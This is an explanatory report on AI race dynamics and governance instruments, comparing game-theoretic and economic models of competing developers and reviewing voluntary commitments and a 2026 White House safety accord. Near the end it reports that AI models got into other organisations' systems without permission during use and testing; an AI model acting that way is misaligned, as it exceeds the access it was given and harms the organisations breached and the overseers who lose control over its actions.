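# Governance instruments for reducing AI race dynamics and commons problems: regulation, transparency duties and monitoring compared

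## Why would competing AI developers take more risk than they want to?

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous software agents. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. Each decides how long to test a model for dangerous abilities, how well to guard it against theft and misuse, and whether to hold it back when the tests go badly. This safety work takes money and time, and a rival may release its model first in the meantime. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because being first brings greater rewards.

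The heads of all three companies signed a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Such statements may be insincere, but a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep building because it could lose by slowing down alone.

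### Two developers and a prize

Suppose that developers A and B are working on similar systems, and that the first to finish earns 10 units of profit. Each can be careful or cut safety. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first and earns 5 units on average. If only one cuts safety, its chance rises to 80%, so it earns 8 units on average and the other earns 2.

Cutting safety also makes an accident more likely, and an accident hurts both companies through lost customers and public anger at the whole industry. Let the expected damage to each be 2 when one of them cuts safety, 3 when both do, and nothing when neither does. The numbers are illustrative. Subtracting the damage from the prize gives these payoffs:

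| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A cuts safety | A 6, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 5 by being careful and 6 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A earns 0 by being careful and 2 by cutting. A does better by cutting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore cut safety and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 5 if both had been careful. Neither gains an advantage, since each still has an even chance of finishing first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same observation about such races in general, that the companies end up in much the same positions as they would have under an agreement, but with riskier systems.

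Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives the exact condition for two identical players as T > R > P > S. T is the payoff for cutting safety when the rival is careful, R when both are careful, P when both cut safety, and S for being careful while the rival cuts it. Here the payoffs are 6 > 5 > 2 > 0.

The table includes only the two companies. Harm that falls on others, and that the decision-maker therefore ignores, is called an externality, and a serious AI accident would cause a large one. The level of care the two companies would agree on may therefore still be too low for the public.

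### When assurance is enough

Now double the accident damage, to 4 when one developer cuts safety and 6 when both do, and leave everything else alone.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 4 |
| A cuts safety | A 4, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

A now does best by being careful if its rival is careful (5 against 4), but it still does better by cutting safety if its rival does (−1 against −2). So there are two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game.

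If p is the probability that B will be careful, A should be careful when 5p − 2(1 − p) > 4p − (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/2. If the damage rises a little further, to 5 and 7.5, A needs only 20% confidence that B will be careful. In the first table, no level of confidence is enough, because A does better by cutting safety even when it is certain that B will be careful.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates the level of risk at which one becomes the other. If winning the race with the AI under control is worth W and a disaster means a loss of D for everyone, building while the other side pauses is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is exactly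 as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, a mutual pause is stable once each side can be sure the other is pausing. A commenter on the essay objected that quick success might let an individual leader live far longer instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large.

Dasdan leans the other way. He thinks it plausible that acceleration is the better choice whatever rivals do, because the first to arrive may capture the market and those who fall behind may not survive, but his argument is informal and he does not claim to have established it. Formal race models allow for both situations. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and find that acceleration tends to prevail when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk, while cooperation becomes more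 stable when the risk is larger. Root (2026) suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

Developers act on the damage they perceive, so two developers can see different payoffs in the same technology. If A expects the larger damage and B the smaller, B will cut safety whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will cut safety too. One optimistic developer is enough to make the others cut safety, so assurance only works among developers who roughly agree about the danger.

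### What experts expect from competition

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the best available substitute is expert judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably grave.

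With "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, the figure fell to 7%. The figure for dangerous capabilities and weapons, which started higher, fell only to 12%. Experts may think competition is easier to address, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate this from other explanations. They also did not define the countermeasures, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind, and they did not ask which ones would work. The percentages reflect the beliefs of specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered for the survey. Such specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a track record do.

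### Three problems under one name

The experts' written comments are in some ways more useful than their scores, because they show how many different things people mean by an AI race. One expert expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", and blamed winner-take-all competition. This is a race in the strict sense. The reward for being first creates the pressure, so a smaller reward would reduce it.

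Another expert thought that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 nuclear reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because they would fear a backlash from the public and regulators. This is a commons problem, in which each party gains from using or endangering something shared, while the harm falls on everyone. On a common pasture, for example, every shepherd profits from adding one more sheep until the grass is gone. AI developers share the physical hazard, since a bad enough accident at one company harms the staff and customers of the others. They also share public trust, which any one of them can use up. The expert was fairly hopeful about this, and suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it.

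Published safety research is what economists call a public good. If one company works out how to tell when a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, every rival can use it without paying for it. Companies therefore usually wait for someone else to do the research, and too little gets done.

Racing, risk to the public and underfunded safety research are separate problems, as the case of a single developer with no rivals shows. That developer has no one to race, but it still puts the public at risk because it counts only its own losses. Underfunding becomes a smaller problem because no competitor can use its results, but the company still earns nothing for the protection its research gives outsiders. The three problems therefore need different remedies. A waiting period for all developers would slow a race without funding any research, and a research subsidy would not reduce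 the reward for being first.

### Reasons to doubt the race to the bottom

Drug companies also profit from being first to market, but they generally don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, writing from OpenAI, raise this as an objection to their own argument. They think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have to bear more of the cost of their safety failures, through government regulation, self-regulation, liability (having to pay for harm in court) and market forces. Together these raise the minimum level of safety that companies maintain even when they compete.

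They give several reasons to expect the same forces to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and developers themselves have trouble measuring it. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, or be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can move to another country. Bad regulation, they warn, can also discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public. These arguments date from 2019, before most of today's AI laws, so the comparison with medicines does not show how large the gap is now. It does suggest that institutions can prevent a race to the bottom.

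A more basic doubt in their paper is that arriving first may not be that valuable. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to become clear, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If that holds for AI, developers gain less from speed, and so from cutting safety to get it. Competition also often benefits the public. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for the firms involved, but it lowers prices for their customers.

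Customers may also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies spend money on making it safer. Competition pushes them to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer invests too, because it can charge more for a safer system.

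But the developer's safety work benefits every agency at once, while each agency bargains over its fee separately. This creates another public-good problem: the developer collects only part of the value it creates, so it may do too little safety work even though the agencies would jointly be willing to pay for more. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one developer, so there is no race between developers. The result is a good reason to expect the market to pay for chatbots that give fewer wrong answers, but it has little bearing on accidents whose victims are not customers.

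### The instruments, and four questions to ask of them

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed a range of instruments against these problems, and several appear in recent laws and bills.

- Voluntary commitments: developers promise to test their models and to hold back dangerous ones.
- Coverage thresholds: lawmakers set an amount of compute (the computing work used to train or run a model), revenue or spending above which a law applies.
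- Transparency duties: developers must publish or report their safety practices, test results or incidents.
- Outside audits: independent assessors check a developer's safety measures.
- Licensing: a developer may not go ahead until an authority has approved.
- Pace limits: waiting periods or caps on research compute restrict how fast developers may advance.
- Compute monitoring: inspectors check where advanced chips are and what they are doing, in order to detect large training runs.
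- International agreements: countries accept the same limits and apply them to their own developers.
- Fines and liability: developers pay for breaking a rule or for causing harm.

Each governance instrument can be judged by whether it reduces the gain from speed. In the first table, a developer that cuts safety gains 1 extra unit if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival also cuts safety. An expected penalty of 1.5 would turn this prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a developer assured that its rival will be careful does best to be careful too. An expected penalty above 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

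A law's effect on a developer depends on whether it also binds every relevant competitor. If a law requires developer A to be careful but does not reach developer B, B earns 6 and A earns 0, less than the 2 A would earn in an open race. A developer can therefore support a rule that limits all competitors at once and oppose unilateral restraint without contradicting itself.

A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If a regulator detects one breach in four, a fine of 8 units deters only as much as a fine of 2 units that is certain to be imposed.

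Where no regulator has the power to punish cheating, developers might still enforce an agreement among themselves by threatening to go back to racing. Dasdan proves when that threat is enough to sustain cooperation, assuming no false alarms and no outside sanctions: (1 − δ)G must be no larger than δψv. G is the one-off gain from cheating, v is how much better off a developer is in each round when all take care than when all cut corners, ψ is the chance of detection, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to this one. In the first table, G is 1 and v is 3. A developer that cares half as much about the next round as about this one will therefore keep to the agreement if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If δ is below a quarter, even certain detection is not enough. A developer that expects this year's race to decide the outcome permanently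 has a δ close to zero, so the threat of renewed racing next year will not deter it.

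## What do formal models say would slow a race?

The payoff tables for two developers show how a race can start, but they are too simple for comparing remedies. A government could try to change how many developers compete, what they know about one another, how much safety work they do or how fast they go. Economists and computer scientists have built models that vary each of these. The results follow from the models' assumptions, not from observations of real developers, and when two models disagree, the cause is often a single assumption.

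### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

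Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains if it alone changes its safety level.

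More teams mean less safety, because a team with many rivals has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never build, while reducing safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. A larger μ increases safety, because winning then depends more on skill than on reducing safety.

The formulas change when teams know more. For μ = 2 and e = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

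| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information adds to the danger because it reveals when a race is close. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, capped at 1. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader takes almost no precautions. Teams that know nothing cannot tell a close race from an easy one, so they choose the same level of safety for both.

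Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster. If five fully informed teams see a rival's success as half as bad as a disaster, instead of equally bad, the risk falls from 67% to 45%. Adding teams reduces the risk only when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

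Each team in this model makes only one choice before the race ends, so no team can notice that a rival has cut corners and respond. Information therefore cannot support an agreement.

### When a rule leaves developers worse off

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to model a race of many rounds, in which developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most. A SAFE developer pays for precautions. An UNSAFE developer skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability p_r a setback wipes out its earnings. A third strategy is to start out SAFE and then copy whatever the rival did in the previous round.

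If the final prize is close, it far outweighs anything the developers earn along the way. Two developers split the prize equally if both are SAFE or both are UNSAFE. If both are UNSAFE, they reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p_r. Both are therefore better off SAFE when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Developers may still end up UNSAFE. A SAFE developer gets half the prize against another SAFE one and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer gets the whole prize against a SAFE one and half against another UNSAFE one. If developers meet both kinds equally often, being SAFE does better only when 1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). When cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 78%, while the earlier threshold is 33%.

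Above 78%, developers are careful without a rule, so adding one changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off choosing SAFE but drift towards UNSAFE, so a rule helps them. Below 33%, they do best if everyone races, and a rule that slows them costs them money. With more than two developers, the range in which a rule helps extends upwards until there is no range left in which developers are careful without one, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer that cuts corners and wins.

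Punishing every unsafe developer therefore has mixed results. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, summarises later work in which such sanctions reduced corner-cutting in the middle range but also suppressed profitable fast development at low risk. A regulator of a new technology rarely knows p_r well enough to tell which case applies. Han and his co-authors instead propose letting developers pledge to one another to be safe, and punishing only those who break a pledge. In their model, this reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing low-risk innovation.

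Welfare here, however, means the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it, and in the variant Han and colleagues report, it also hurts the others in the race. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, so a disaster risk of almost one in three can count as worth taking. Adding the public's losses would shrink the range in which a rule does harm, so the warning about overregulation applies much better to failed products than to catastrophes.

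The recommendation also depends on how far off the prize is. When it is far off, earnings along the way matter more than final victory, and careful strategies tend to prevail. They sometimes prevail even where more risk-taking would leave everyone better off, and in those cases Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk. In a long race, the chance of detecting unsafe work has a large effect on behaviour, while the speed advantage of unsafe work has little.

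### What a month of delay is worth to a racing developer

In these models developers choose how careful to be, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, holds safety effort fixed and has them choose how fast to go. The paper considers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research. A developer that devotes a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner, but with less safety knowledge accumulated on the way.

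A catastrophe at any one developer destroys every developer's future profits. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds of winning the prize over a rival by a factor of e^κ.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces H, so a V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

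Now consider one developer, level with its rivals, deciding whether to arrive a month later. Its own models account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the danger by only V/N. It pays for the delay in two ways:

- Its profits come a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- Its chance of the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Write π for the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake, Π/(Π + NB). As a fraction of what the developer expects to earn, the loss is then κ(N − 1)π/N.

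The developer accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays all developers together. The hazard falls by the full V and no developer falls further behind its rivals, so developers as a group gain from another month of delay whenever V ≥ r.

Gan's main case has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With that κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. The right-hand side is then 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing developer would therefore refuse a month's delay that reduced hazard by 5%, although all three would gain from a shared month's delay that reduced it by more than 0.25%.

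### Comparing remedies in Gan's scenario

Gan's calculations give these outcomes for three developers. Each spends 5% of its compute on safety research unless the table gives another figure.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at each rival | – | 57% |
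| All race with 25% of compute on safety | 75% | – | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Early arrival wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Unilateral restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. Most of that effect comes directly from one developer almost ceasing to endanger the rest. If its rivals had not reacted, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response contributes only around 4 of the 18 percentage points. Rivals may not respond at all to milder restraint. When developers are nearly tied, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the value of the business, and otherwise they speed up. Gan's figures fall exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

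Requiring more safety work reduces the danger, but developers respond by racing harder. When everyone must spend 25% of compute on safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. They lose nothing by doing so, because this model leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real developers need that revenue and would probably race less hard than the model predicts. The same safety share under a common rule brings the probability down to 4.1%.

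In the ideal case, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow developers as much as a common rule. Each discovery would advance all competitors equally, so no developer could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of moving the shared frontier. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some work private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation omits deliberate misuse of published capabilities, which matters a great deal for any actual policy of openness.

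Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. An audit changes none of the terms in Nr + κ(N − 1)π, so each developer still gains as much from arriving early. Audits could lead developers to do more safety work, though the effect just described would partly offset this. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because at the common rule's pace another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% at which a developer would choose it alone.

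In Gan's model, the prize for speed and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Removing the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each developer count all the hazard from its own research lowers it to 33%. Gan's headline figure is that the prize explains over 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but this depends on removing the prize first. If developers are first made to count the full hazard, the prize explains 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%.

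### How much rests on the inputs

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gives a figure of 40% for a regime in which the government caps each company's estimated risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same 40%, and uses this to set how fast safety knowledge accumulates. In the resulting model, each year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of its former level.

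Gan therefore assumes the benefit of delay. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. V would be negative, and neither racing developers nor a group under a common rule would slow down.

The strength of the contest, κ, is also in a sense an input. Gan set it so that racing developers would put 50% of their compute into research, the pace he wanted to represent. The 8.3% is therefore how strong the incentive to race must be if developers go that fast when delay is this valuable, and not a measurement of the incentive they face.

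If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces hazard by at least 1.7%. That threshold is still about seven times the one under a common rule, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The gap in probability between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the prize explains only 44% of it on average. A common rule therefore still has an advantage, but the results no longer support the claim that the prize is the main cause of the gap.

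If the probability of disaster is below about 11.8%, no value of κ puts the equilibrium at 50% research, because discounting and shared hazard alone would push developers past that level. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for comparable disasters. Gan expects his figure to be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. Each month is then more dangerous, so getting through quickly avoids more exposure, and again no κ produces a 50% share. Developers still race in a short takeoff. With κ held at 0.075, they put the maximum of 95% into research if the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 77% to 79%. A takeoff this short is a real possibility, since median forecasts of its length from a model by the AI Futures Project run from 9 to 18 months.

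The 69-month figure also needs care because Gan assumes that each developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of the rule. After 69 months, compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the developer's entire starting compute. The common rule in his table therefore limits the share of compute used for research while total compute grows enormously. A rule that also stopped this growth would have different effects. A government willing to impose only a year's delay would get about 40% of the reduction in risk.

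### Progress that rivals cannot see

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they build capability at any moment and react to each other. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety research has reached, and the hazard may grow with the gap. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

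The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. If both pace, they give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with the effective hazard, a single measure of the danger of racing.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing and would not want even an easily enforced agreement, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The race would harm only the public, which the payoffs leave out. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer a firm's best choice, even against a rival that always races. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game.

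Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. With α = 2 and β = 1, they fall from 0.5 and 1 when safety research moves at half the firms' top speed to 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine tenths of that speed. Besides making models safer, funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, an effect that a fixed safety share in Gan's model does not capture.

Firms usually develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, during which neither firm can see the other's progress. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out and starts racing too. In the middle range of hazard, firms keep pacing only if L is below a threshold.

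In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest lag the firms can tolerate rises with the hazard. This example uses the values above with g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever capability exceeds safety. The firms can tolerate a lag of 0.2 units of time if the hazard is 0.7, 0.6 units if it is 0.9, and any lag if it is 1. The units are arbitrary, but the pattern shows that secrecy does most damage when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and they mention METR, which tests frontier models, as an example.

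Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in the newer model it makes restraint possible. In the older model, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut safety before a single final contest. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival speed up can retaliate, and the rival knows this in advance. Disclosure is thus more likely to help where developers have already agreed on a pace and can still respond to a breach. Without an agreement, they may only learn from it how hard they need to race.

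Fudenberg and Koh's model makes agreement easier than it would be in practice, because both firms know exactly how far safety research has progressed. Real developers disagree about that, and each could sincerely believe its own pace is safe.

### Fewer developers, or fewer resources

A government could also change the number of competitors or the resources they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, if more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

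Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

Whether limits on compute are useful depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into safety. Restricting chips in such a market could therefore slow the race but make the resulting AI more dangerous. In a crowded market, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see merit in combining fewer competitors with more resources for each, and in a cautious public project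 that would encourage private firms to slow down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 working paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, also studies compute prices and safety subsidies.

They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. In their model, if a firm credibly promises to go slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one developer makes a drastic cut, but only from 50% to 35%. Whether unilateral restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how much rivals slow down in response, which nobody has measured.

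The case for having fewer competitors depends partly on how a model treats hazard. In Gan's model, two developers put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four put 95% into research and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer brings its own hazard instead, individual research shares can fall as the number of developers rises, although total risk still increases in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

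Polborn (2025), writing alone a year before the joint paper, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player most inclined to recklessness. A merger between two cautious developers would do little good, because the reckless one would still determine how reckless everyone is. Since Polborn obtained opposite answers from two reasonable models, theory gives only weak support to encouraging mergers.

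### A weak rule in the wrong place

These models all describe rivals, but many AI products involve one developer that trains a general model and another company that adapts it, for example for medical use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety requirement that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe than no requirement.

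Suppose, in a small example that follows their model, that a product earns 4 units of revenue for each unit of safety and that the two companies split the revenue equally. Each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. This happens at 1 unit each, so the product reaches a safety level of 2.

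| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Adapting company must reach 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, adapting company 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A minimum of 1.8 leads the developer to stop spending on safety, even though the product would have exceeded 1.8 without the rule. The developer knows that the adapting company must bring the product up to 1.8 whatever state it arrives in. Stopping saves the developer 1 unit and reduces its revenue by only 0.4. The adapting company does all the safety work and barely breaks even.

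Setting a minimum for both companies prevents this. Each can then rely on the other's contribution, and both earn more than they would with no rule, so they have reason to support the regulation. The gain depends on customers paying for safety, as they do in Tsoy's model, so it shrinks when accidents harm people who aren't customers. The developer is still tempted to leave safety to the next company whenever the law holds only the next company responsible for the finished product.

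## Can developers restrain themselves without a law?

AI developers have been making safety promises to the US government and the public since 2023. Formal models suggest that developers will break such promises once they benefit from doing so, and their record so far allows a preliminary test of that prediction. The chemical and nuclear power industries have longer records of trying to regulate themselves, in each case after a disaster.

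### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the White House. The commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and self-replication, and to share information about risks, according to the center's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*.

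More companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of them on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%. A low score means that outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because it can guard its weights well without publishing how.

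The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) created a voluntary federal review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

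*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters to a racing developer because, if the review delays a release, a company that takes part can fall a month behind one that stays out.

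The detailed framework was still confidential in September, when a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy may protect security information and trade secrets, but it also makes it hard for developers to know what their rivals have agreed to.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, so the Accord does not concern only systems far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

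1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
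4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open whether governments should later turn the measures into law. The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". The first deadlines came later. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

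### The argument over the Accord

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, welcomed the Accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He considers the Accord better than waiting for an international agreement. He also said that safety is the developers' job and that public fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

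Even someone more worried than Sacks could support the Accord for practical reasons. Developers know their own systems better than any agency does, and they could start without waiting for Congress. The clause on hacking also addresses something that had already happened. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents during testing. Lawmakers could later adopt standards that the companies had worked out together and tested.

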